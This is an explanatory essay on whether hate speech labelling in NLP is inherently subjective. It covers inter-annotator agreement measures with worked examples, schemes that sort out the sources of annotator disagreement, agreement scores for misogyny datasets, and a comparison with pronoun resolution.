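# Whether hate speech detection is an inherently subjective task, and how that claim is tested

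## Why do annotators disagree, and why does the reason matter?

Hate speech detection is a task in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. A program classifies a text, most often a social media post, as hateful or not. Roughly, a hateful text attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion, nationality or sex, though researchers have never settled on one definition. The programs learn from examples labelled by hand, and researchers test them on further hand-labelled examples.

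Annotators often label the same post differently. Many NLP researchers attribute this to the task being inherently subjective, meaning that two people can understand a post the same way, disagree about whether it is hateful, and both have a defensible answer. But careless work, vague instructions and unclear posts also produce different labels, and the finished data does not distinguish an accidental click from a considered judgement.

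Researchers often contrast hate speech detection with linguistic tasks that they assume have a right answer, such as anaphora resolution and natural language inference (NLI). Anaphora resolution means deciding what a pronoun or other referring phrase refers to, for example whether "she" is Anna or Maria in "Anna told Maria that she had won". NLI, also called textual entailment, means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "A man is playing a guitar" implies that a man is playing an instrument, but not that he is on a stage.

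### Making a hate speech dataset

A team first collects texts to label. Of the 135 datasets that Wang, Caines and Hutchings surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 70 drew on Twitter (now X), and 73 picked out posts by searching for keywords or hashtags. A random sample would contain very little hate. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, after trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022.

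The team also writes the instructions, including any definition of hate speech. Wang and colleagues found no reported definition for 23 of the 135 datasets; 71 used an earlier one and 41 supplied their own. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators relabelled existing datasets under a new definition, and their labels generally agreed poorly with the original ones, especially in French. Some of that disagreement may come from the change in definition rather than from carelessness or conflicting values.

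Annotators, the people who assign the labels, may be crowdworkers, staff of campaigning organisations or the researchers themselves. The team behind *HateDay* (2024), another dataset of tweets from one day, recruited annotators by email and paid them between 5 and 24 US dollars an hour, depending on country, education and experience. Crowdsourced datasets mostly have around three labels per item, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), and a majority vote often decides between them. The chosen label becomes the gold label, which everyone who later uses the dataset treats as correct. *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican Spanish videos, had only two annotators, so a majority vote could not settle their disagreements. The team used the hate label in those cases to have enough examples of each class.

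When a majority vote decides the gold label, a post that two of three annotators called hateful gets the same label as a post that all three did. Unless the team publishes the individual labels, readers can see the disagreement only in a summary figure for the whole dataset.

### Measuring agreement

That figure is a measure of inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. The simplest version, percentage agreement, divides the number of items on which two annotators agree by the total number of items. Its weakness is that two people who never read the posts would still agree on some of them by luck, and on a great many if one label is far more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for luck:

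kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the agreement available beyond chance, and the numerator is how much of it the annotators achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Suppose two annotators, A and B, label the same 100 posts. Each calls 10 of them hateful, but only 5 posts are on both lists.

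| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not hateful | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 posts, so observed agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each still labeled 10% of posts "hateful" but chose those posts at random. Both would say "hateful" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "not hateful" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

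Kappa is only 0.44 despite 90% agreement because nearly all of the agreement was on posts that neither annotator flagged as hateful. Of the ten posts that A called hateful, B confirmed five. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one annotator's uses of that label that the other confirms. Here that proportion is 0.50, and a small correction (0.05 / 0.90) lowers it to 0.44. If hateful posts had made up half the sample, with each annotator flagging 50 and 45 of those flagged by both, percentage agreement would again have been 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80. A reader can therefore learn very little about a hate speech dataset from 90% agreement alone, and kappas from datasets with different shares of hateful posts are hard to compare.

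Kappa can fall to zero even when annotators agree on most posts. Had B called nothing hateful, the two would still have agreed on 90 posts, but chance agreement would also have been 90%, so kappa would have been zero. Something similar happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harms from AI, where kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets for which one annotator used only the dominant label. The study therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. However, *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that AC1 can be positive even when annotators label at random, provided they strongly favor the same labels. It seems safer to look at agreement on hateful and harmless posts separately.

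Two other coefficients turn up constantly in this literature. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators by counting pairs. If two out of three annotators call a post hateful, one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the post scores one third. The average over all posts is the observed agreement, while chance agreement comes from everybody's labels pooled together, not from each annotator's own rate. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

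alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha tolerates missing labels and can weight disagreements by severity, so that "harmless" against "hateful" counts more than "offensive" against "hateful". For yes-or-no labels, it is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa. On the hundred posts above, alpha is 0.447 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.444.

A widely used scale from 1977 calls agreement scores between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and those between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial". Content analysts have been stricter, asking for at least 0.8 and allowing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that such thresholds are not universally accepted, and that scores vary with the balance of labels, the number of annotators and how fine-grained the label scheme is.

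Published agreement scores for hate speech vary widely. In *MexHat*, two annotators per clip sorted Mexican videos into three classes and reached a kappa of 0.416. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), three annotators per tweet reached 0.82 on 10,193 tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish, which the team attributes to standardised guidelines and cultural training. The samples and procedures differ too much to isolate any one cause of the gap, but it does show that low agreement is not a fixed property of the task.

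The *MexHat* team called its kappa of 0.416 moderate "given the subjectivity of the task". Such remarks are typical, but kappa cannot show that subjectivity caused the disagreement. In the worked example, the ten posts that divided A and B could all be slips, cases the instructions failed to cover, or real differences of judgement, and kappa would be 0.44 in every case. High agreement does not prove that the task is objective either, since, as Artstein and Poesio observe, two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

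### Where disagreement comes from

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives an account of the possible causes of disagreement, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews in late 2025 with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It divides annotation into four stages: designing the task, managing annotators and collecting labels, assessing quality, and improving or settling the labels. Problems from different stages can look identical in the data, so the paper groups them by their source into five categories. The example posts below are invented.

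An error occurs when the annotator does not follow the instructions. For example, the instructions might exempt people who report abuse they have suffered, and a post might read, "A man on the bus called me a filthy foreigner and nobody said a word." An annotator scanning for insults marks it hateful. The interviewees tended to blame errors more on tiredness or this kind of shortcut, such as going by keywords, than on cheating.

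Ambiguity, in the sense that Harvey and colleagues give it, is a gap in the instructions. "Landlords are parasites, every last one" is an attack on a group, but a rule against attacks on "social groups" leaves it open whether landlords are one. Impossibility is a gap in the item itself. "They should all go back where they came from" might concern refugees or weekend tourists, and without the rest of the thread no annotator can know. (Many other authors call both of these ambiguity.)

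A label is subjective when it depends on the annotator's own values, beliefs or assumptions. For example, two annotators can understand "Women are just naturally better with small children" in the same way and apply the same rule against demeaning generalisations, but still disagree about whether the sentence demeans anyone.

The fifth source is the annotator's identity, which can be a problem whatever label they give. For example, a team may want to know how wheelchair users take the post "So brave of you to go out in that thing!" but have no annotators who use wheelchairs. *Data Annotation as Measurement* gives the example of a language model labelling data that was supposed to record human preferences.

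*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) offers an earlier and more widely cited scheme, which traces disagreement to individual differences, stimulus characteristics and context. Individual differences cover annotators' opinions and values, as in the post about women and children. Stimulus characteristics are features of the text that permit several readings. In "The Polish builders finished our roof in a day. Typical", the last word could be praise or a sneer. Context is the occasion of labelling. The same annotator might mark "Great, another mosque, just what this street needed" as hateful in the morning but not at the end of a long session, because their mood has changed or their attention has lapsed.

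The two schemes overlap less than they seem to. Basile and colleagues assume that the task has been defined and run properly, so their scheme hardly covers unclear instructions, which Harvey and colleagues treat as a separate source of disagreement. Basile and colleagues also deny that disagreement is limited to matters of opinion. They cite studies that found frequent disagreement in part-of-speech tagging and in coreference, the task of deciding which expressions refer to the same thing, which includes anaphora resolution.

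The sources of disagreement are also hard to separate. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort causes into data, task and annotator factors, but add that the same text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. For example, a longer list of protected groups would settle the landlord post, which suggests that the instructions were at fault. But a rule that every generalisation about the sexes counts as hateful would also settle the post about women and children, and it would be odd to conclude from this that the annotators had disagreed only about the rules.

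*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) offers one way to sort disagreements about toxic comments. It classes those that shrink when annotators receive more context, expertise or time as reducible noise, and treats those that stay constant as worth recording. An experiment could at least test for this difference, but nobody can supply unlimited context, so the irreducible part is always partly an estimate.

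Work outside hate speech gives a reason to test why annotators disagree. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S, et al., 2023), two specialists in human rights law highlighted the facts that bore on the outcome of court cases. Their agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.24. The analysis pointed mainly to missing information about the legal context, such as which allegation was the principal one. Without that analysis, the disagreement could easily have been attributed to differing legal philosophies.

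### What hangs on the diagnosis

If disagreement is error, a majority vote corrects it fairly well. Suppose every post has a right answer and each of three annotators independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. The vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same post, which happens 2.8% of the time. Retraining annotators or dropping careless ones reduces error further.

Voting helps much less when the instructions are unclear, because annotators may all fill the gap in the same wrong way. The instructions need to be rewritten instead. For *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), annotators sorted 500 samples of hate speech into types such as stereotype and conspiracy theory. They disagreed substantially, discussed the contentious cases and ended up with written decision rules. Items that are impossible to label need the missing thread restored, or can be left out.

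Mistaking the cause of disagreement can also hurt annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators, and refused to pay for it. Disagreement on that scale more probably came from problems with the instructions or the items, which hiring new annotators would not have fixed. Harvey and colleagues' own interviewees felt pressure to resolve disagreement. Most calculated agreement and tried to get it high, while conceding that high agreement does not make labels correct. Several believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still had to produce one gold label for each.

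The two camps give opposite advice on subjectivity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* suggests treating it like ambiguity, with better instructions and a more refined set of labels. Basile and colleagues would keep every annotator's label, a position now known as perspectivism, and use the distribution of labels (the soft label) instead of a single true label. They argue that removing disagreement discards information and hides the true nature of the task.

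Adding annotators makes a majority vote far more stable, but it can also hide legitimate disagreement. Suppose that 40% of competent, attentive readers find a post hateful, 60% do not, and neither group is making a mistake. A majority vote among three randomly chosen annotators will label the post hateful about 35% of the time, so the gold label depends largely on which annotators were chosen. With 101 annotators, the figure drops to about 2%. The dataset will then almost always record the post as not hateful, with no sign that 40% of readers would disagree.

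## Who calls hate speech labelling subjective, and what do they mean?

In that example, we assumed that neither the 40% nor the 60% were mistaken. Many NLP researchers assume the same about real annotators of hate speech, but they do so for different reasons and do not all mean the same thing by "subjective".

### Where the claim comes from

In an early opinion paper on the topic, Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm (2011) argued that what she called subjective natural language problems deserve more attention because they challenge the field's usual methods of evaluation. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, quote her description of human judges as sensitive to sensory demands, tiredness and outside factors at a particular place and time. This idea of subjectivity is broad enough that a slip caused by tiredness could count, though most later authors would call it an error.

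Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, defined subjectivity more narrowly. A task is subjective if something about the judges inherently influences the judgement, and objective if the judgement depends only on the thing judged. Basile places part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on) near the objective end of the scale, where annotators who disagree have usually interpreted the rules differently or made mistakes. He argues that people's differing opinions about offensive language are all correct, so a dataset should give them equal weight.

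Basile warns that agreement scores on a subjective task mix the difficulty of the task with divergence of opinion, so he does not base his claims on them. Instead, he ran a simulation to separate difficulty from opinion. Ten artificial annotators, split into two equal groups, labelled 1,000 items. One setting, "difficulty", raised the chance of a wrong label. The other, "subjectivity", raised the share of items on which the label depended on the annotator's group. A classifier trained on the majority labels became less accurate as difficulty rose, but this relationship weakened as subjectivity rose. It became much clearer again when Basile trained and tested a separate classifier for each annotator.

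Basile chose the amounts of error and subjectivity in the simulation, so it cannot show how much of either exists in hate speech data. But a similar calculation shows how either could produce the same agreement score. If every item has a right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong 10% of the time, two annotators agree on 82% of items. If nobody makes mistakes but the two groups of five give opposite labels on 32.4% of items, pairs of annotators also agree on 82% of items on average.

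Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, state that judging hate speech is "quite subjective, given the nature of the phenomenon". They reason that agreement may be low because hate speech is controversial and controversy divides annotators. Their working hypothesis is that differences between groups of annotators carry information and are not just noise. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) claim more cautiously that disagreement in tasks such as hate speech detection "may reflect" differences of opinion across groups.

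The claim has since become a premise for organising research. Learning With Disagreements is a series of shared tasks, which are competitions where teams build programs for the same datasets. The first, in 2021, included only one task that the organisers considered subjective, humour detection. The second concentrated on misogyny, hate speech and offensive or abusive language. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, say they scored programs mainly against soft labels because "the existence of a 'truth' cannot be assumed". Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, call the second edition's subjects "inherently subjective phenomena". They say this in passing, to explain the choice of data, and offer no evidence for it.

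Saying that a right answer "cannot be assumed" to exist is a weaker position than Basile's, because a researcher can hold it without believing that every sincere answer is right.

Cercas Curry and colleagues, who reject the claim, say that the field found high disagreement among annotators and took it as a sign that the concepts themselves are subjective. This description is only partly fair, since Basile argues from a definition and Akhtar and colleagues argue from the nature of hate speech. It fits Almanea and Poesio (2022) better. In *ArMIS*, they call it an intuition that annotators will not agree on subjective tasks, and say that agreement scores for misogyny support it. But if subjectivity is the accepted explanation for low agreement, low agreement cannot also be independent evidence of subjectivity.

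### The agreement scores for misogyny

*ArMIS* is a dataset of Arabic tweets labelled for misogyny, defined broadly enough to include sexism. To motivate it, Almanea and Poesio collected scores from five earlier projects. Anzovino and colleagues (2018) classified tweets as misogynous or not, and then by type. *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2018) did much the same for English and Italian. *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) covered hate against women and immigrants in English and Spanish. Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski (2021) labelled Danish posts in *Annotating Online Misogyny*, and Mulki and Ghanem (2021) labelled Levantine Arabic tweets.

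| Project | What annotators judged | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Anzovino and colleagues | misogynous or not | 0.49 |
| Anzovino and colleagues | type of misogyny | 0.37 |
| Fersini and colleagues | misogynous or not | 0.81 (English), 0.96 (Italian) |
| Fersini and colleagues | type of misogyny | 0.45 (English), 0.68 (Italian) |
| Basile, Bosco and colleagues | hateful or not | 0.83 (English) |
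| Basile, Bosco and colleagues | aggressive or not | 0.73 (English), 0.47 (Spanish) |
| Zeinert and colleagues | misogyny (Danish) | 0.54 |
| Mulki and Ghanem | misogyny (Arabic) | 0.83 |

The scores run from 0.37 to 0.96, but they do not all measure agreement on the same question. Almanea and Poesio cite 0.45 and 0.68 as low agreement on misogyny in the Evalita data, and then cite 0.81 and 0.96 as high agreement on misogyny in the same data. The original report shows that the same six experts agreed well on whether a tweet was misogynous (the higher pair) but much less on which of five types it belonged to (the lower pair).

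Fersini and colleagues call the choice between types of misogyny "highly subjective" because the types overlap. They label one example, which tells women to play their role and go back to the kitchen, as "stereotype", but it would fit equally well under "dominance", which covers assertions of male superiority. Two annotators with the same opinions about women could still choose different types. Better category definitions, or letting annotators choose two types, would remove much of that disagreement, so it does not seem to be evidence that misogyny is a matter of opinion.

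The scores from *SemEval-2019 Task 5* are not kappas either. They are "average confidence" values from the crowdsourcing platform, which combine agreement between annotators with a measure of each annotator's reliability. The organisers supplied test items with correct answers to check that reliability. The values therefore partly reflect how well annotators matched the organisers' judgements, and using them assumes that at least some items have right answers. The Spanish data scored 0.89 on the main question of whether a text was hateful, but Almanea and Poesio quote only its 0.47 for aggressiveness.

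A smaller puzzle is why agreement on whether a text is misogynous differs so much between studies. Anzovino and colleagues obtained an agreement score of 0.49, while Fersini and colleagues, who reused the earlier project's types of misogyny, obtained 0.81 and 0.96. Mulki and Ghanem's three annotators were unanimous on 5,529 of 6,603 tweets.

Almanea and Poesio suggest that agreement is low when annotators have different biases and high when their biases match. This may be right, but agreement scores alone can't test it, because it fits any score. Subjective judgement could produce 0.49 if the annotators' biases differed, or 0.96 if they shared them. Testing the hypothesis requires measuring the annotators' views separately, as Almanea and Poesio went on to do by recruiting annotators with different religious beliefs.

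Another possible explanation is that the Danish posts were harder to label. Fersini and colleagues found tweets by searching for slurs, monitoring likely victims' accounts and downloading the histories of users who openly declared hatred of women. Many of these tweets are crude threats and insults. The most common type of misogyny in the Danish data was neosexism, the denial that women still face discrimination. One post asks whether any research shows that childbirth is the reason mothers miss out on promotions. Even annotators with similar politics might hesitate over that, since it could be a sincere question. But Zeinert and colleagues had also recruited annotators for diversity of age, gender and background, which would favour Almanea and Poesio's hypothesis. The score of 0.54 is consistent with either explanation. Some of the Danish disagreement also came from misunderstandings rather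 than differences of opinion, and annotators cleared these up at weekly meetings where they discussed disputed posts.

### Five things "subjective" can mean

One tweet in the 2023 shared task reads, "It's an invasion of soldiers not a migration of refugees." Two of its six annotators called it hateful. Someone who says this label is subjective could be making at least five different claims.

The simplest is that annotators disagreed. Nobody disputes this, but, as with the *MexHat* kappa, it says nothing about why.

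A stronger claim is that the label depends on the annotator's values or beliefs, which is roughly Basile's definition. Perhaps the two annotators who objected to "invasion" are more sympathetic to refugees. But a label can depend on values and still be wrong. Jurors' prejudices may influence whether they believe a defendant committed a burglary, but they don't change whether the defendant committed it. Basile's conclusion that all the opinions are correct therefore needs a further premise, that there is nothing for them to be wrong about. That premise is easier to accept if annotators are reporting whether a tweet offends them than if they are judging whether it is hateful.

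Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues (2023), in *Social or Individual Disagreement?*, accept that annotators' attitudes matter but dislike the word "subjective" and prefer "opinion task", a term from social psychology. An opinion task differs from a logic puzzle because society does not treat any answer as the correct one. It also differs from a question of personal taste, such as which ice cream someone prefers, because the answer places the person on one side of a social conflict, as calling a joke about women sexist does.

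Chulvi and colleagues wanted to support the view that disagreement comes from social positions rather than individual quirks, so they asked 76 psychology students to label 210 Spanish jokes as sexist or not. They predicted that adding annotators beyond a certain number would not increase disagreement. They drew 10,000 random groups of each size from 3 to 45 students and found that the variability of the agreement score levelled off at about 12 students. This helps in deciding how many annotators to hire, but it is weak evidence about the source of disagreement. Even if each student had a purely personal idea of sexism, the average agreement between pairs would hardly depend on the size of a random group, and its spread would narrow as the groups grew.

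The third claim is that more than one label is valid. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines subjective tasks as those with "multiple plausible labels rather than a single valid ground-truth". But a plausible label is not always valid. Two doctors may give different plausible readings of a blurred X-ray when only one of them is right.

This claim requires what philosophers call faultless disagreement. Max Kölbel, in a 2004 paper, defined it as a case where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. If one annotator means "this tweet upsets me" and the other means "this tweet does not break the platform's rules", they have not contradicted each other, so they do not disagree. If one of them overlooked the word "not" in the tweet, they do disagree, but that annotator has made a mistake.

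The obvious objection is that if the tweet is hateful, anyone who denies it believes something false and is therefore mistaken. Kölbel replies that truth is relative to a perspective, so "This tweet is hateful" can be true from one annotator's perspective and not from another's, and people are at fault only if they believe something that is not true from their own. Annotators can still make errors on a subjective task. For example, an annotator who considers all talk of invasion hateful but clicks "not hateful" has made a mistake by their own standards. The dispute is about whether a judgement that something is hate speech can be true from one perspective and false from another.

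Truth might also be relative to a culture rather than a person. Cercas Curry and colleagues distinguish the two positions, suggesting that humour may be subjective while a society's norms define beauty. On the cultural view, two annotators from the same society who disagree about the "invasion" tweet cannot both be right, but the correct answer could have been different in another country or century. It would then be a mistake to treat every disagreement as legitimate or to apply one country's gold labels to the whole world. In practice, it is hard to decide whose norms apply to a tweet that people in many countries can read.

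Finally, the concept of hate speech may itself be vague or contested. A vague concept has clear cases at either end and no sharp boundary between them. Annotators may agree that hostility towards a group is what matters but disagree about how much of it turns a complaint into hate. With a contested concept, people disagree about what matters. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave art and democracy as examples of "essentially contested" concepts. These are terms of praise or blame with several components, and people who rank the components differently argue endlessly about the terms' proper use, with respectable arguments on each side.

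Hate speech fits this description quite well. Akhtar and colleagues first write that an explicit call to violent action characterises online hate speech, but later say that the term usually refers to disparaging people because of characteristics such as ethnicity or gender. The "invasion" tweet does not explicitly call for violence, but it arguably disparages refugees, so an annotator could give it either label depending on the definition.

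People who build a dataset can settle that kind of disagreement for their own purposes by choosing a definition. Their choice doesn't show that the rival definition is mistaken, and people may keep arguing about which is better. But the strongest version of the subjectivity claim requires annotators to disagree about the tweet under a common standard, and two annotators who apply different definitions are not yet doing that.

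### Ambiguity and polyphony

Khurana and colleagues add a distinction that applies to single texts. An input is ambiguous if information is missing, so that it allows several interpretations. It is "polyphonic" if several valid perspectives on it coexist. The two properties are independent of each other, which gives four combinations, each with an example from hate speech detection:

| | One perspective | Several perspectives |
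|---|---|---|
| **Clear meaning** | "Exclude those \*\*\* from society" | "I hate boomers" |
| **Unclear meaning** | "I will take this b\*tch out" | "Wow, they are such a great community" |

The third example may be about walking a dog, but an annotator cannot know whether the speaker means a woman or an animal. Once that is known, the disagreement should disappear. Everybody understands "I hate boomers", but people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. The remark about a great community has both problems, because it may be sarcastic, and annotators who agree that it is may still disagree about how serious the insult is.

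A program should handle ambiguity and polyphony differently. When a text is ambiguous, the program should identify the possible interpretations or ask for clarification. Polyphony instead requires it to represent the different perspectives and, ideally, what causes them. A soft label of 50% hateful could result from either. Khurana and colleagues examined the experiments in 64 papers and found that researchers had paid too little attention to the difference.

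They do, however, use "subjectivity" broadly, to cover both ambiguity and polyphony. Two people who take "b\*tch" to mean different things may have identical views about hate speech, and each might accept the other's label after learning how the other understood the word. Only in polyphony do people understand the text the same way and still disagree.

Even the disagreement over the boomer example may partly reflect a gap in the instructions, which is how Harvey and colleagues' scheme would explain the similar post about landlords in the previous section. Twitter's policy, as Akhtar and colleagues quote it, lists age among the protected characteristics, so an annotator applying that list would have little reason to exclude boomers. Annotators might still disagree over whether "I hate" is an attack or only a grumble. A text that is polyphonic under one set of instructions may therefore be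 much less so under another, and only an experiment can show how much disagreement remains.

### What does "inherently" add?

To call a task inherently subjective is to say that the subjectivity belongs to the task and is not a by-product of how somebody set it up. The datasets from the 2023 shared task make it doubtful that this holds for every item. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues report how often all annotators of an item gave the same label:

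| Dataset | Texts | Items with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse | conversations with AI systems | 86% |
| HS-Brexit | tweets about Brexit and immigration | 69% |
| ArMIS | Arabic tweets | 65% |
| MD-Agreement | tweets on three US and pandemic topics | 42% |

Some of this agreement is due to chance. About 20% of the ConvAbuse examples were abusive, and three annotators who each marked a random 20% as abusive would be unanimous on 52% of items. The actual figure is well above that. The MD-Agreement team, by contrast, chose tweets because they were likely to divide people. The share of contested items in a dataset therefore depends partly on which items the researchers chose, and is weak evidence of how often people would disagree about the hate speech they meet online.

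Khurana and colleagues accept that a generally subjective task will contain items on which everyone agrees, such as severe hate speech. In their view, a program should first recognise whether an item calls for several perspectives. This treats subjectivity as a property of the item rather than the task. But the boomer example shows that subjectivity also depends on the instructions. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2022 that instructions can be written either to invite annotators' own views or to impose one standard. And if Almanea and Poesio are right about matching biases, a tweet that divides a mixed group of annotators might not divide a like-minded one.

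It seems best, then, to think of subjectivity as depending on the item, the question asked about it and the population of annotators. On this view, "inherently subjective" could still mean that, for a substantial share of items, competent annotators from the relevant population would keep disagreeing under any reasonable instructions that still ask about hate speech.

The last condition is needed because researchers can always get annotators to agree by changing the question. An instruction to mark every post that contains a word from a fixed list would produce almost perfect kappas. But annotators following it would miss "Wow, they are such a great community" and mark posts by people quoting the abuse they had received. A defender of the subjectivity claim could fairly say that these annotators are no longer labelling hate speech. But if every rule that produces agreement counts as changing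 the question, no result could ever count against the claim.

### What genuine subjectivity predicts

Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities using agreement scores from a single round of labelling, but more data, such as repeat labels from the same annotators, can help. In the earlier calculation, both groups of simulated annotators agreed on 82% of items. If random error caused the disagreement, an annotator who labelled the same items again would contradict their own first labels on 18% of them, whereas if the cause was a difference between two error-free groups, the annotator would repeat every label.

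The table shows roughly what each cause should lead to, though real annotators will not fit it as neatly and their views may change.

| Cause of disagreement | Same label on a second occasion? | Do differences follow the annotator? | Do they survive clearer instructions and more context? | Can the annotator defend the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | often not | no | yes, as new slips | no, the annotator withdraws it |
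| Misread rule | yes | yes | no | only by citing a rule that does not exist |
| Gap in the instructions | often | often | no | yes, under one reading of the rule |
| Unclear text | sometimes | sometimes | no | yes, under one reading of the text |
| Difference in values | yes | yes | yes | yes, under a shared reading of both |

No single column is enough. Someone who believes that the word "migrant" is always a slur will mark the same posts as hateful each time and will differ from colleagues in a regular way. Those labels are stable and patterned, but they are errors if the instructions say otherwise. People can also keep making slips after the instructions change.

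Three of the six annotators of the HS-Brexit data were Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom, and the other three formed a control group. On some tweets, all three immigrants saw hate and all three members of the control group did not. The reverse never happened, although random slips would have produced splits in both directions. A difference in values would explain this pattern, but so would a difference in competence, if the control group failed to recognise hostility that the immigrants knew from experience. Both labels may be defensible if the groups differed in values, but only the immigrants' label is defensible if the control group missed the hostility.

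This is why the annotators' reasons matter. If a member of the control group changes a label after learning that a hashtag in the tweet is a common term of abuse, the original label seems to reflect a gap in knowledge. The case for genuine subjectivity would be stronger if the annotator already knew this, understood the tweet as the immigrants did, and still argued that it criticised a policy and not a people. It would be stronger still if the immigrants heard that argument and still disagreed, but accepted that a reasonable person could hold it.

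## Do linguistic tasks such as anaphora resolution have one right answer?

Calling a task subjective implies that other tasks are not. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) contrasts offensive language detection with linguistic tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence). When annotators disagree on these linguistic tasks, the more likely cause is unclear guidelines, and an adjudicator (another person, often an expert) can usually settle the matter by picking one of the conflicting labels. The paper treats subjectivity, bias and ambiguous text as part of offensive language detection and other "social computing tasks", and argues that researchers should measure and analyse the resulting disagreement instead of discarding it.

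If careful annotators agree about grammar and equally careful annotators disagree about hate speech, the disagreement seems to come from the nature of the task. This argument holds only if careful annotators do agree about linguistic tasks, or if an adjudicator who settles their disagreements is finding the right answer rather than choosing one of several defensible ones.

### A pronoun with two antecedents

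In "Anna told Maria that she had won", Anna presumably meant one of the two women by "she". The next sentence will usually show which, so an annotator who can't decide probably just needs more of the text.

Other pronouns are harder to resolve. In a dialogue that researchers at the University of Rochester recorded, one person plays the manager of a railway company and plans deliveries with a partner. The manager asks the partner to "send engine E2 off with a boxcar to Corning to pick up oranges", and then adds, "and while it's there it should pick up the tanker".

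A careful reader could argue that the first "it" refers to the engine, since the manager ordered the partner to send the engine, and engines collect wagons. Another could argue that it refers to the boxcar, which the manager mentioned more recently and which needs to be in Corning to take on the oranges. Both readers know English and have read the whole exchange, but it may not settle the question, because the engine and the boxcar travel together and the plan works either way. The manager may never have had a particular one in mind.

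In *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, Poesio and Artstein (2005) asked 18 students at the University of Essex to link each noun phrase in this dialogue to its antecedent, the earlier phrase or passage it referred back to, if there was one. They were supposed to link an ambiguous phrase to every possible antecedent. Nine students linked the first "it" to both the engine and the boxcar, six linked it only to the engine, and three only to the boxcar.

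Poesio and Artstein call an ambiguity explicit if annotators notice and mark it, and implicit if only the disagreement between annotators reveals it. Half the students noticed that this pronoun had two readings. The other half each saw only one, and they did not all see the same one.

An ordinary agreement score exaggerates how far apart the students were. The 18 students form 153 pairs. In 54 pairs, both students gave the same answer. In 81, one student accepted both antecedents and the other accepted only one. The remaining 18 pairs gave incompatible answers. If every difference counts as full disagreement, the students disagreed in 65% of pairs. Poesio and Artstein instead used a version of Krippendorff's alpha that counts a difference as one third of a disagreement when one answer contains the other. That lowers the figure for this pronoun to (81/3 + 18) / 153, or 29%.

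Partial credit raised the agreement score for the whole first half of the dialogue only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54, excluding place names, which almost everyone labelled identically. The Danish misogyny posts also scored 0.54, though scores from such different tasks are not strictly comparable, and the students had only an hour of training. Still, Poesio and Artstein did not conclude from the low score that what a pronoun refers to is a matter of opinion.

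*Annotating (Anaphoric) Ambiguity*, a companion paper by Poesio and Artstein on the same experiment, counts the ambiguous cases. The students agreed perfectly on 65 of 148 phrases (44%). For 63 phrases (43%), more than one student chose each of at least two readings. At least one student marked 23 of those 63 as ambiguous, but nobody marked the other 40. Researchers who rely on annotators to report ambiguity will therefore miss much of it.

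Udagawa and Aizawa (2019), in *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding*, found a similar gap in a simpler setting. Their annotators read dialogues between people describing patterns of dots to each other, and selected the dots that each phrase referred to. They marked only 4.65% of their judgements as ambiguous, but two judgements of the same phrase were not identical 13.1% of the time. The word most strongly associated with these mismatches was "it". Some of the mismatches were probably slips.

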